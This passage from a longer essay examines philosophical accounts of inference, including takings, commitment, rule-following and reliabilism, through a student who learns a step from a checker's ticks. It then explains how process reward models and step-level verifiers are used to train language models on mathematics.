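Someone can see that a conclusion follows without yet drawing it. Chudnoff imagines a reader who sees how the formula for choosing r things follows from the earlier steps, but is interrupted before she can accept it. It is also unclear how an intuition could lead her to accept it. If she has the intuition that a conclusion C follows from a premise P, she would naturally come to believe that C follows from P. She could then infer C from P and this belief, but she would be adding a premise, as Achilles did.

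Chudnoff's solution is that the intuition also works as a command. A visitor who tells her host that she is freezing is describing how she feels, but also asking him to turn down the air conditioner. He suggests that, in the right context, an intuition that P supports C can similarly direct a person to infer C from P. If she obeys, she infers from P alone, because the command was to infer C from P. Chudnoff admits that he can't say exactly when an intuition has this effect, and he allows that some inferences may happen on autopilot without one. Those inferences would not need the one thing that, on Hlobil's explanation, testimony can't supply.

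Hlobil himself gives up the intuitional construal in the companion paper. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A person who has measured them can rationally believe that they are equal while they still look unequal, because a seeming doesn't commit her to anything. If taking were only a seeming, she should also be able to rationally draw a conclusion while judging that her premises don't support it. But that is always irrational, as Hlobil emphasised in earlier work on bad inferences.

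He considers requiring the reasoner to have both a belief that the inference is good and an intuition on which she bases that belief. The belief would commit her to the inference, and she couldn't get the intuition from the checker. But he thinks anyone who proposes this has to explain why inference should need such a complicated combination. He prefers to treat inferring as a single act, in which the reasoner, by drawing the conclusion, takes the premises to support it.

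## The view that the commitment is made in drawing the conclusion

Hlobil thinks that drawing a conclusion and taking the premises to support it are one act. If so, nobody first takes her premises to support a conclusion and then draws it for that reason. Most philosophers who believe in takings have assumed that people do this. Blake-Turner calls their assumption the Standard View, and he rejects half of it in his own account of inference.

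He keeps one claim from Boghossian's Taking Condition, that a transition from premises to conclusion is an inference partly because the reasoner takes the premises to support the conclusion. He rejects another, that this taking comes first and helps to cause her belief in the conclusion.

The second claim is attractive because people often have takings that they don't use. Someone might take the fact that the accused is his friend to support her innocence, but base his conclusion that she is innocent on her unassailable alibi. He hasn't inferred anything from the friendship. On the Standard View, this is because his taking about the friendship didn't move him to the conclusion.

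### Boghossian's rules

In Boghossian's example of an ordinary inference, he wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. He concludes that the streets are wet. This takes little effort, but he counts it as a conscious and voluntary mental action. A taking that occurs in such cases can't be lengthy reflection, and Carroll's regress shows that it can't always be a premise. Boghossian answers that the reasoner follows a rule, here modus ponens, which guides him to the conclusion without being a premise. He doesn't think that rule-following can be analysed further. According to McHugh and Way, he even argues that the Taking Condition challenges a naturalist view of the world.

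In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris argues that a rule is the wrong kind of thing to do this job. As a rule for beliefs, modus ponens is roughly that if someone may rationally believe p and "if p, then q", she may also believe q. But a person working out whether Socrates is mortal is thinking about Socrates, and the rule isn't about him. To apply it to her beliefs about Socrates, she would need to use modus ponens.

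Boghossian could say that the reasoner is committed to the rule without having a belief about it. Valaris replies that if this commitment is only a disposition to believe in line with the rule, it needs explaining as much as the inference did. If it is supposed to explain why believing this way seems rational to her, it sounds very much like a belief. The rule would also still be about her beliefs, while she is thinking about Socrates.

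### Why another cause doesn't help

One of the three problems Blake-Turner raises for the Standard View is explaining where takings come from. If a reasoner has to infer each taking, she needs an earlier taking for that inference, and another regress begins. Crispin Wright (2012) concluded from the regress facing Boghossian's account that the Taking Condition should be dropped. Blake-Turner doesn't think the problem is insoluble, but he says Boghossian has not solved it.

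The student seems to have a simple solution, since she can take the premise to support the conclusion because the checker says it does. If Graham is right that people can believe what they hear without inferring it, this wouldn't start a regress. But it wouldn't explain how the checker came to take the premise to support the conclusion, or how anyone reasons without a checker.

Blake-Turner also complains that rule-following explains very little. The difference between following a rule and merely doing what it says, perhaps by accident, is at least as hard to explain as the difference between inferring a conclusion and merely being caused to believe it.

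His most serious problem concerns what a taking is supposed to add. Suppose Neville believes some premises and takes them to support a conclusion, and these states together cause him to believe it. This could still be a fluke. If two beliefs can cause a third without inference, it is hard to see why adding a taking to the causes must produce an inference. The word "even" could stick in the student's head just as easily if she also believed the checker's word about the step. She would then have the premise, the taking and the conclusion, all causally connected, without having inferred anything.

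One could reply that the causes have to work in the right way. Marcus, in *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity*, doubts that anyone can say what the right way is while treating the causing as separate from taking the premises to support the conclusion. He imagines a demon who gives him a disposition to believe whatever his beliefs support, and to believe it because they support it. He could have this disposition without any view about how those beliefs are connected, and then he still wouldn't be inferring. Marcus concludes that taking the premises to support the conclusion must itself amount to coming to believe the conclusion.

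### The hereby-commit account

Blake-Turner also stops treating the taking as one of the causes. On his *hereby-commit account*, an inference has four features:

1. The reasoner believes the premises.
2. These beliefs cause her to believe the conclusion.
3. That transition constitutes her taking the premises to support the conclusion, and so commits her to the linking claim.
4. The transition does what the thought "I hereby commit to the premises' supporting the conclusion" would do, though she needn't have any such thought.

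The word "constitutes" is crucial in the third clause. In Blake-Turner's example, your breaking a vase constitutes, in the right circumstances, your being in deep trouble. To have broken the vase in those circumstances is to be in trouble, not to start a chain of events that ends in trouble. Likewise, the taking isn't an effect of moving from premises to conclusion, and it certainly isn't a cause of it.

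He explains the fourth clause by comparing inference with promising. A person can make a promise by saying "I promise to deliver the message", or by nodding solemnly when asked to promise. She commits herself by speaking or nodding, so she doesn't have to be committed already. An actor who says the same words on stage promises nothing, because his words don't put him under an obligation. In the same way, Hermione's inference about burritos differs from Ron's drift to the same belief because hers commits her to the claim that her premises support her conclusion.

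This stops Carroll's regress because the taking comes into existence when the reasoner draws the conclusion, so it is neither a premise nor an earlier state that needs its own origin. Blake-Turner also thinks the view shows what is special about inferring. In drawing a conclusion, a reasoner settles for herself whether her premises support it, and others can then criticise how she settled it.

Commitment explains why people can criticise a reasoner, but not why her conclusion is justified. Someone who concludes that pancakes are delectable because Hagrid likes them is fully committed to the link between the two, and may still have no justification for his belief. So the account identifies which transitions are inferences, but doesn't explain what makes an inference good.

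It also gives up part of what made the Taking Condition appealing. Boghossian wanted the reasoner's view that her premises support the conclusion to help explain why she believes it. On Blake-Turner's account, her belief in the premises is enough to cause her belief in the conclusion, and her taking explains only why the transition counts as an inference. Blake-Turner replies that action works similarly. Some intentional actions carry out an earlier intention, but in others the intention is present only in the acting. A person who catches a falling cup does so on purpose, though she never decided to beforehand. This reply is reasonable for quick inferences like Boghossian's about the rain, but less convincing when someone studies a proof for an hour and draws the conclusion only once she is satisfied that it follows.

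### What is left for an endorsement to do

Blake-Turner accepts that people sometimes rely on an earlier taking, and he deals with these cases by distinguishing two kinds of taking. A *generic* taking is any state that commits someone to the claim that some premises support some conclusion. The *corresponding* taking of an inference is about exactly that inference's premises and conclusion. If a reasoner relies on an earlier, generic taking, he says, it serves as one more premise. She then makes a corresponding taking about the longer list of premises in drawing her conclusion.

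He doesn't apply this distinction to testimony, but it suits the student very well. Suppose that she believes the checker and reasons like this:

1. n² is even.
2. "n² is even" supports "n is even". (The checker said so.)
3. Therefore, n is even.

Her belief in line 2 is a generic taking, which the checker can give her. But the taking that corresponds to her inference is that lines 1 and 2 *together* support line 3. The checker hasn't endorsed that, and she commits herself to it when she draws the conclusion. If she asked the checker to endorse it too, she would only get another generic taking.

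The distinction also affects where the fault lies if the endorsed step turns out to be bad. The student would have been wrong about line 2, and may have trusted the checker too much, but her inference from lines 1 and 2 would still be good. A classmate who had gone directly from line 1 to line 3 would have made a bad inference.

The checker's encouragement might lead the student to stop hesitating and go directly from line 1 to line 3 herself. People sometimes make a promise because a friend has assured them that they can keep it, and the promise is still their own. None of the four clauses requires her to see *why* the conclusion follows. But Blake-Turner would count the checker's word as a premise if she relied on it, and otherwise it would only be a prompt. He can therefore agree with Hlobil that nobody infers merely by accepting testimony, without requiring an intuition for every inference.

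### Understanding and ruling things out

Marcus would require more of the student, because he explains taking in terms of understanding. He thinks that anyone who understands "if" well enough to believe "if p, then q" already knows that this and p together guarantee q. If she has both premises in mind together, she can't help believing q unless she gives one of them up. She infers q by becoming conscious that it must be true. In a later chapter, *Inference without Regress*, he says that inference requires only a proper understanding of the premises and conclusion.

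The words "in mind together" matter because people do fail to combine their beliefs. Marcus describes a professor who learns that her children's school is closed and fumes about losing a day's writing, but keeps packing their school bags. In some sense she believes both that they are going to school and that they aren't, but she can't hold the two beliefs in mind together.

Marcus uses an example of Chudnoff's to show what this implies about testimony. A cone and a cylinder have the same base and height. Anyone who understands the words can see that the cylinder's volume is greater, but it takes some geometry to see that it is three times as great. A person who knows no geometry might learn this from a mathematician friend. Marcus agrees with Hlobil that that person would then be using the friend's word as a further premise. The mathematician needs no such premise, because the connection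 is part of what she understands about cones and cylinders.

But many people who know this fact about cones probably learned it from a teacher and never saw a proof. After years of using it, an engineer might infer the volume of a cone from the volume of a cylinder without thinking of her teacher. Marcus would have to decide whether the fact has become part of her understanding of cones or is still a premise she got from someone else. If the fact can become part of her understanding through use, perhaps the trained student's rule about even squares can too.

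Marcus's account also fits deduction much better than other reasoning. He suggests that a person who infers from astronomical evidence that the sun rises every day sees this as what *must* be true once she has set aside bizarre alternatives, but he defers the question of what kind of "must" this is. Blake-Turner counts the poor fit with non-deductive reasoning as a point in favor of his own account, on which a reasoner commits herself only to the claim that her premises support her conclusion, however strongly or weakly.

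Valaris thinks of reasoning as ruling out ways the world might be. To believe that a conclusion follows from a premise is to rule out every way the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Alma believes that the roses are red but has never considered whether they are coloured. When she does, she immediately rules out their being red without being coloured. She had already ruled out their not being red, so she now believes that they are coloured. Given what she already believed, coming to believe that the conclusion follows just is coming to believe the conclusion. For weaker inferences, Valaris suggests that people ignore far-fetched possibilities. Raji sees Bob leave an exam looking happy. In all the normal situations that fit what she saw, Bob did well, so she infers that he did well.

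If this is right, the checker's word may be enough for the student to infer that n is even, which would make inferring on another's word surprisingly easy. She believes that n² is even, and when she accepts that it follows that n is even, she rules out the remaining ways for n to be odd. She has then come to believe both that the conclusion follows and that it is true, and on Valaris's definitions these are the same change in her beliefs.

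Valaris could reply that the reasoner hasn't *recognised* any possibilities for herself. He compares recognising the possibilities in which a statement is true with picking out Barack Obama in a crowd. Someone who knows where Obama is standing only because a friend told her hasn't exercised that skill. If that is right, an inference requires the skill as well as the belief that the conclusion follows, and the checker can supply only the belief.

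### Being guided by a reason

Neta's theory also applies to beliefs that people already hold. Neta (2015), in *Basing is Conjuring*, introduces the subject with the example of So-Hyun, who sees a Chinese Crested dog. She recalls that hairless dogs that look like that are typically Chinese Cresteds, and at the same moment her friend Adede tells her that it is one. She has two independent reasons for the same belief and might hold it on the basis of either. The student is in the same position if she finishes the algebra just as the checker puts a tick beside it.

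Neta's answer, as Blake-Turner describes it in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, is that a reason guides someone because she represents it as justifying what she believes or does. But she can't be in this state unless she is also manifesting a disposition to let the reason guide her, so it seems that a checker can't give it to her. The student can accept that her belief about n² justifies her belief about n and still not be guided by it, so accepting this can't be the state Neta describes. Neta's requirement also makes the theory harder to refute with Hlobil's example of Hardy and Ramanujan, since an ordinary belief about justification would no longer be enough for an inference.

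Blake-Turner objects that Neta gives these states too much content, since they represent themselves as well as the justification of a belief. Titus and Carter, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, doubt that views like Neta's can succeed. They think philosophers usually describe basing either as a general causal process, which could occur in someone who doesn't appreciate her reasons, or as involving special states that link the reasons to the belief, which leads back to a regress. In their view, combining the two doesn't solve the problem. They propose starting instead from the competence people exercise when they gain knowledge by reasoning.

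### Attaching force to an argument

Hlobil denies that takings are states with a content like "these premises support this conclusion". He starts from judgment. To judge that it is raining is to take it to be true that it is raining, but that isn't a second judgment about the first. It describes how the thinker relates to what she judges. Hlobil calls this relation attaching *doxastic force* to a proposition. In the same way, a person who infers attaches *inferential force* to an argument, by which he means a set of premises together with a conclusion. If she attaches this force while believing the premises, she can't fail to believe the conclusion. In Hlobil's dissertation, this act is one of reflectively endorsing the inference as good. (The reasoner does this endorsing herself, so it isn't a verdict that she could get from someone else.)

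This neatly explains why takings can't come from testimony. A hearer who accepts testimony comes to believe a proposition that the speaker asserted, whereas a taking is neither a belief nor directed at a proposition. Hardy can believe everything Ramanujan tells him about 1729 without attaching inferential force to Ramanujan's argument. Blake-Turner thinks Hlobil's case against treating takings as representations isn't decisive. He also finds the notion of attaching inferential force somewhat obscure, though his own notion of a transition that commits someone is not obviously much clearer.

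A checker's verdicts could still affect whether the student's inferences are rational. On Hlobil's view, it is irrational to make an inference while judging it to be bad or while suspending judgment about it. Suppose the student has done the algebra and sees why n must be even, but the checker mistakenly marks the step with a cross. If she believes the checker or becomes unsure, she can't rationally go on making the inference. She can once the checker changes the cross to a tick. The tick removes her doubt, but she makes the inference because of what she understood from the algebra.

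### When does a transition commit someone?

According to Blake-Turner, Hermione's transition commits her and Ron's doesn't, but he gives no test for commitment that we could apply without already knowing which of them had inferred. If a transition commits someone only when it is an inference, and is an inference only when it commits her, we can't use the account to settle a disputed case like that of the trained student. She moves smoothly from believing that a number's square is even to believing that the number is even. Everyone agrees that her first belief causes her second, but they disagree about whether she thereby commits herself to the link.

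Blake-Turner replies that an account can be informative without such a test. A promise must not be made under duress or as part of a play, but he doubts that anyone could complete this list of conditions without relying on the idea of a promise. People still learn something important about promising when they learn that it puts the speaker under an obligation. He allows that it may also be impossible to spell out the role described in his fourth clause in terms completely independent of inference, but he thinks that causation, constitution and commitment explain more than an unanalysed notion of following a rule.

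This is a fair answer to the charge that the account is empty, but the comparison with promising fails when we try to test whether someone has made an inference. To find out whether a man who said "I promise" really promised, people can look at his surroundings, such as whether he was on a stage. Blake-Turner insists that whether a transition is an inference depends on its *intrinsic* nature. If so, neither the student's surroundings nor the fact that her teacher holds her responsible for her answers can settle whether she made an inference.

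Other accounts offer conditions for inference, but they have drawbacks. In *Inferring as a way of knowing*, Koziolek says that some beliefs must cause another in a way that actually or potentially produces knowledge, or the believer must mistakenly come to think that this has happened. Blake-Turner objects that this gives inference two separate definitions and has to take knowledge as basic. Applying the account to the trained student would also be controversial, because people disagree about whether her habit can give her knowledge.

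Blake-Turner's survey of the literature on reasons suggests some evidence of commitment, though he doesn't offer it as a test. Someone who treats one thing as a reason for believing another is disposed to cite it when asked, and to give up the belief if she learns that the reason doesn't support it. The trained student may well do both. Suppose she wrongly concludes that n is divisible by 4 because n² is, and someone shows her that n could be 2. If she admits that she drew a bad conclusion and looks for others like it, that is good evidence that she had committed herself. If she only says that steps like this one usually get a tick, it is much more doubtful that she had.

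## The view that a reliable disposition is enough

A trained student who can only say that steps like hers usually get a tick may not have committed herself to the link. Some philosophers think this doesn't matter, because an inference doesn't need a taking. Others hold that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't defend it. The two claims are independent, but together they suggest that the trained student both infers that n is even and is justified in believing it.

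### Inferring without a taking

McHugh and Way share Blake-Turner's worry about where takings come from. A detective who infers from the fingerprints on a weapon that the butler used it can see the prints, but she can't see that they support her conclusion. If she infers this from a general principle about fingerprints, she needs another taking for that inference. McHugh and Way concede that an intuition might not need justification, but they find it unclear how an intuition could lead her to the conclusion. Chudnoff tried to solve this problem by treating intuitions as commands.

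They also think the evidence for takings is weak. If every inference involved a belief that the premises support the conclusion, anyone who made an inference while judging it to be bad would be contradicting herself, which would explain the irrationality Hlobil noticed. But it is just as irrational to believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. This can't be explained by saying that each belief requires a further belief that there is a reason for it, because then having one belief would require having infinitely many.

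McHugh and Way do accept that a reasoner *treats* her premises as supporting her conclusion. She uses them in a way that would be appropriate only if they did support it, so she can defend what she does only if the link holds. In this weak sense, the trained student is committed to the link without having any thoughts about it. McHugh and Way, in *What is Reasoning?*, go on to explain reasoning by its aim, which is to get fitting attitudes, such as true beliefs. (Hlobil replies in *Goodness-Fixing Isn’t Good Enough* that this doesn't satisfactorily explain what is wrong with drawing a conclusion while denying that the premises support it.)

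Smithies objects that takings can't account for all inferential knowledge. Someone goes to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel their bike ride because of the forecast, and wakes up knowing that she will. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!" It is hard to see how she could know who is there except by inference, but she has no concept of support.

Boghossian could say that the cyclist, at least, has a tacit belief about support. Smithies agrees that reflective adults usually have such beliefs, but he thinks the inference sometimes explains the belief. People often decide whether one thing supports another by supposing the first and noticing that they are ready to conclude the second. The trained student, asked whether the evenness of n² supports the evenness of n, might likewise say yes because she finds herself ready to make the step. She then takes her premise to support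 her conclusion, but that is not why she draws the conclusion.

An unreflective kind of taking may offer a compromise. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, suggests that philosophical work on rational dispositions and research on animal reasoning point to this kind of taking. A toddler or a trained student could presumably have it.

Rosa's *In order to be rational you need to know how to reason* argues that a belief is rational for someone only if she knows how to reason in a certain way, which sounds like something she could learn by practice. Rosa has also examined recent attempts to stop Carroll's regress, including both those that treat taking the premises to support the conclusion as a belief and those that don't. He finds them all inadequate and concludes that there is a strong initial case for allowing inference to be blind.

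### Rules built into the mind

Smithies doubts that anyone can explain in simpler terms which causal connections between beliefs are inferences. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum try to by contrasting inference with association. Someone who learns that bananas are red will stop inferring that a thing is yellow because it is a banana. But if she merely associates two thoughts, a good argument won't break the association. It fades only after she repeatedly encounters one without the other.

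They call the basic kind of inference a *bare inferential transition*. It takes a thinker from one thought to another because the structure of the thoughts fits a logical rule built into her cognitive system. A rule is built in if, whenever she has thoughts that fit its first half, the system produces a thought that fits its second half, unless something interferes. She doesn't have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress doesn't arise.

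They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues in which people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, and then saw p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to be aware of it. This made q easier to process. Showing them q in the same way didn't help with p, although the sentence had mentioned both. So people seem to apply modus ponens without noticing.

On this account, training does not enable the student to infer that n is even from the evenness of n² alone. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a mere disposition to conform to a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for the rule to be built in. They also require the rule to be a logical one, which applies whatever the thoughts are about. A step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" counts as an inference only if the thinker also uses the thought that red things are coloured. The ticks may have taught the student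 that any number with an even square is even. If she uses that thought, she can infer that n is even by a built-in rule, but from two premises. Otherwise she only associates the two thoughts. The same two possibilities apply to the classmate who did the algebra, so on this view nobody infers the conclusion from the evenness of n² alone. Hlobil's contrast between Ramanujan's one premise and Hardy's two would then disappear.

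The account does supply a test for whether someone is inferring, which Blake-Turner's lacks. If the student drops her bad step about divisibility by 4 as soon as she sees the counterexample, she was probably inferring. If she agrees with the correction but keeps making the step until she has been marked wrong enough times to lose the habit, it was an association.

A logician who rejects modus ponens may still have it built into her mind, so that she reaches the same conclusions as everyone else but doesn't endorse the step. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum therefore describe a richer kind of inference, in which the thinker is also disposed to think "this, *therefore* that". Months of ticks could give the student this disposition too. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deliberately don't address whether either kind of inference justifies anything.

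### Conditional reliability

Goldman observes in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to false beliefs, while perception and memory mostly lead to true ones. He proposes that beliefs from perception and memory are justified because these processes mostly produce true beliefs. Reasoning needs separate treatment, since even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. He calls a process *conditionally reliable* if a sufficient proportion of the beliefs it produces are true, given that the beliefs it starts from are true. On his view, an inferred belief is justified if the process is conditionally reliable and the premises are justified.

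The trained student does very well by this standard. A whole number is even exactly when its square is. If she misreads her problems so often that only 60% of her premises are true, only 60% of her conclusions will be true, but she never infers a falsehood from a truth. So whenever her premise is justified, her conclusion is too, even if she can't say why. Goldman allows for this, since he holds that a person's belief can still be justified when she has forgotten the compelling evidence she once had and can't justify the belief herself. Unlike that person, though, the student never knew the algebra that supports her inference.

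It also matters how we describe her process. Her drills may have given her a broader habit of assuming that any divisor of a number's square also divides the number. For divisors from 2 to 10, this is always right with 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10, right half the time with 4 and 8, and right a third of the time with 9. If each divisor comes up equally often, the broad habit takes her from a true premise to a true conclusion about 81% of the time. So when she concludes that n is even, her process is perfectly reliable if we describe it as a rule about 2, but only about 81% reliable if we describe it as the broad habit.

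Goldman admits he can't say exactly how broadly to describe processes. He suggests counting only those that can start from beliefs about any subject. Otherwise, if the Pope were infallible, anyone who inferred whatever the Pope asserted would be justified, which Goldman thinks is wrong. But a habit that works only on even squares wouldn't count either. The process to assess might be something like "making the steps that training has made feel natural", and its reliability depends on who does the training.

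### Blind reasoning

In Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian argues that a justified premise and a valid step are not enough to justify a conclusion. Someone could believe that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and that n is greater than 2, and infer that xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. This step never fails, because Fermat's Last Theorem is true. But Boghossian says it would be absurd to call her justified if she knew nothing of Andrew Wiles's proof and hadn't checked the numbers.

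Still, he objects to inferential internalism because justifying modus ponens requires using modus ponens, so he thinks some inferences must be "blind but blameless". He proposes that people may follow a rule blindly if they couldn't have one of the concepts in it without reasoning that way. For example, nobody can think "if" thoughts without being prepared to use modus ponens, so nobody could have checked the rule first. It is therefore unfair to blame them for not checking.

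This risks letting people become justified in believing theorems just by inventing words. Boghossian imagines the concept *flurg*. To have it, a person must be willing to call every elliptical equation flurg, and to infer that whatever is flurg can be correlated with a modular form. She can then conclude that every elliptical equation can be correlated with a modular form, which Wiles had to prove on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem. Boghossian replies that flurg is a defective concept, since nobody can have it and still ask whether anything really is flurg. A careful theorist would say, "*If* some property works like this, call it flurg," but she can't introduce "if" in the same way, because she would already need "if" to do it.

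The student gets little from this. She can understand "even" and still wonder whether numbers with even squares are even, so her drilled step isn't part of having the concept. The checker couldn't help by teaching her the word "squeven", for whatever has an even square and is therefore even, because that would be another flurg. Boghossian's account entitles her to use modus ponens, but her confidence in the drilled step has to come from somewhere else. The entitlement to modus ponens is itself controversial, and Demont's complaint about externalism is directed at it.

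### Training someone and telling her something

A checker's tick can affect the student in two ways. She learns from it that the step she just made was correct, and she can remember this and treat it as evidence. The tick may also train her, making her more inclined to take the same kind of step next time, even if she never thinks about the tick again.

The difference becomes clear if she learns that the checker had been ticking at random and happened to get everything right. If she believed the linking claim on the checker's word, she has lost her reason for it. If she makes the step from habit, her reason for thinking that n is even is still that n² is even. She has lost no premise, though the news may give her grounds to distrust her habit.

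Someone who learned long division at school doesn't cite her teacher as a reason for believing that 1,728 divided by 12 is 144. We usually think that her schooling explains how she came to divide correctly, while the division itself supports her answer. Similarly, a verifier's corrections can give a reasoner a good disposition without being grounds for any of her conclusions.

So the checker may be able to give the student the step itself. But this doesn't refute Hlobil, who never denied that training could do this. The student didn't learn to make the inference by accepting what the checker said, and another student who ignored what the ticks meant might have learned it just as well.

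### A pupil who could have learned the wrong step

Suppose two pupils learn from checkers who mark with answer keys. The first pupil's checker has a correct key, and she learns to infer from n² being even that n is even. The second pupil's checker has a key with a misprint, and she learns to infer from n² being divisible by 4 that n is divisible by 4. Both make their inferences quickly and find them obvious, but neither can explain them. If the checkers had swapped keys, each pupil would have learned the other's inference, so nothing about the first pupil herself made her more likely to learn the valid step than the invalid one.

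An externalist can reply that much of what people know is like this. A child with a misprinted multiplication table would come to believe that 7 times 8 is 54 as readily as other children learn that it is 56, yet the others still know it. On this view, justification depends on how the pupils actually reason. The first pupil is justified because her step always leads from truth to truth, and the second isn't because hers fails half the time, even though neither can tell which of them she is. This is a good reply, but the multiplication table is a slightly easy case, because anyone who doubts it can add up seven eights.

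The case is harder if the first school picked its key at random. Goldman's principle requires the *premises* to have a good history, but it sets no condition on how the pupil acquired her way of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) discusses a similar problem, the case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant invented by Laurence BonJour. Norman suddenly believes that the President is in New York, with no evidence for this or for his own powers, and he doesn't seem justified. Jack Lyons answers that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that develops through learning and innate constraints. He thinks readers assume that Norman got his power in some other way, such as a neurosurgical prank.

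An externalist could adapt this to inference, and add that the learning must tend to produce reliable habits. A good checker would meet this condition, and a random key would not. Using the invented pass rates from earlier, suppose the checker judges each kind of step the same way every time, and the student picks up every kind that passes. About 93% of her habits will be valid. She could also be about 93% confident in a single step on the checker's word, but only if she knew something about the checker's record. Her habits can be reliable without that knowledge.

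Fumerton and Leite would still say that she lacks justification unless she is also justified in believing that her premise supports her conclusion. She could get that belief from the checker's record, but then her justification would depend on the record rather than on her habit. Smithies would let her infer without any such belief, and Goldman would let her conclusion be justified without it. They can say that she lacks understanding rather than justification.

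This seems right if her habit never extends beyond even squares, since being unable to explain the step doesn't make her wrong more often. It is less plausible if the habit spreads to 4, 8 and 9, because her lack of understanding then makes her less reliable, and the externalist cares about reliability.

Fermat's theorem is a harder case for the externalist. Suppose a pupil has been drilled to conclude that xⁿ + yⁿ is never equal to zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Her teachers know about the proof and have made sure that she is never wrong, but she has no idea that a proof exists. If a confident classmate tells her that the step is a mistake, she has no reasoning to recheck, whereas a student who did the algebra about even squares could go over it again. The externalist can say that the pupil is justified until the classmate speaks and merely loses her justification more easily than the other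 student would, while Boghossian would say that she never had any.

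## How process supervision uses a verifier's verdict on each step

The pupil drilled on Fermat's theorem learns from verdicts on her work without learning the reasons for them. Developers train some language models in much the same way. A language model is a program that writes text one small piece, or *token*, at a time, using probabilities that depend on the text so far and on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. On a mathematics problem, it often writes a *chain of thought*, or intermediate text, before its answer. In *process supervision*, a verifier judges each step of that text, and developers use the verdicts to adjust the model's weights or to choose among solutions it has written. In *outcome supervision*, the verifier judges only the final answer.

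Under outcome supervision, a checker would read only the last line of the student's proof and mark the proof correct if that line was "n is even", however bad her argument was. Process supervision should catch the bad argument, but whether it does depends on where the verdicts come from and how developers use them.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

The verdicts usually take the form of numbers, called rewards. In the notation of *VeriGate* (2026), x is the problem and y is the whole solution. The outcome reward is a single number,

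R_out(x, y),

which is typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The process reward gives a number to each step:

r_proc(x, y_<t, y_t).

Here y_t is step t, and y_<t is everything the model wrote before it. The formula has to include the earlier text because a step can follow from some premises but not others. Developers train a second model, called a *process reward model*, to supply these numbers.

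The numbers affect the first model through its weights. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the standard rule. With x and y as before, training moves the weights θ in the direction

E[ Â(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y in response to x, and E is an average over problems and solutions. The ∇ term is the change in the weights that would make y more probable. The number Â, called the advantage, determines how large the change is, and a negative advantage makes y less probable. In one common method, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two out of four solutions are right, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in a solution gets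 the same advantage, so a bad step in a solution that happens to end well becomes more probable along with the rest.

Rewarding only the final verdict can discourage good steps in a failed solution and encourage bad ones in a successful one. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to correct this with step verdicts. One is to make the reward for the whole solution 0.4 times the share of steps that pass plus 0.6 times the final verdict. A failed solution in which nine out of ten steps pass then gets 0.36 instead of 0. Another is to set the advantage to zero wherever a step's verdict disagrees with the final one, so that training neither encourages nor discourages that step.

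### Labels that measure promise

Human verdicts on steps are expensive. The best-known collection, PRM800K, has about 800,000 of them, which cover only 12,000 problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human judges with an automatic procedure. A model starts from the step in question and completes the solution N times. If a₁ to a_N are the answers it reaches and a* is the correct one, there are two ways to label the step, which *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) sets out as follows:

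soft label = (number of answers a_j equal to a*) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one a_j equals a*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose 6 out of 8 completions reach the right answer. The soft label is 6/8, or 0.75. The hard label is 1, as it would be if only one completion had succeeded. Wang and colleagues trained their process reward model on hard labels, and they named the two values "has potential" and "no potential".

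These names are accurate, because the label measures how promising a step is, not whether it is valid. Suppose the problem is to determine whether n is even or odd, given that n² is divisible by 4. A model writes "so n is divisible by 4", which doesn't follow, since n could be 2. But anything divisible by 4 is even, so all eight completions could easily end with "n is even", and the invalid step would get a perfect label. A valid step could get a label of 0 if the model that completes the solutions isn't good enough to make use of it, and the same step would get a higher label with a better model.

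The source of a verifier's training labels seems to matter in practice. ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there isn't one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a verifier that cleared every sound solution but found only half of the first errors would score about 67. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 28.9 for a reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K's human labels. Both were versions of the same small model, but the solutions they were trained on also differed.

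Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, label validity directly, counting a step as valid if its conclusion can be derived from the initial facts and the earlier steps. To produce flawed solutions, they corrupt one step of a correct derivation and usually have a symbolic prover confirm that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow. They then recompute the remaining steps as if the corrupted one were true, so the later steps follow from the earlier ones even though some of the earlier ones are false.

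Ordinary verifiers don't always distinguish a step that doesn't follow from one that follows from something false. Fan and colleagues show a model checking a solution to the problem of raising 0 to an enormous positive power. The solution gets 1 instead of 0 because it uses the rule that a positive number to the power 0 is 1. The model rightly marks that step as wrong. It then marks the next line, which only repeats the answer, as wrong too because it depends on the bad step. The student's checker judged only whether her step follows.

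### Three places where a verdict can enter

A verdict can serve as a reward during training, where it is only a number in the calculation that changes the weights. The model never receives the verdict as input, so it cannot accept or doubt it, whereas the student could remember a tick as evidence. After training, the model may write different steps, but its text contains no record that a verifier approved them.

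Verdicts can also be used to choose among finished solutions. For example, the model writes eight solutions and the verifier picks the one with the best scores. The chosen solution may be better than the model's usual work, but choosing it doesn't change the model's weights. The model therefore learns nothing and is just as likely to write bad solutions to the next problem.

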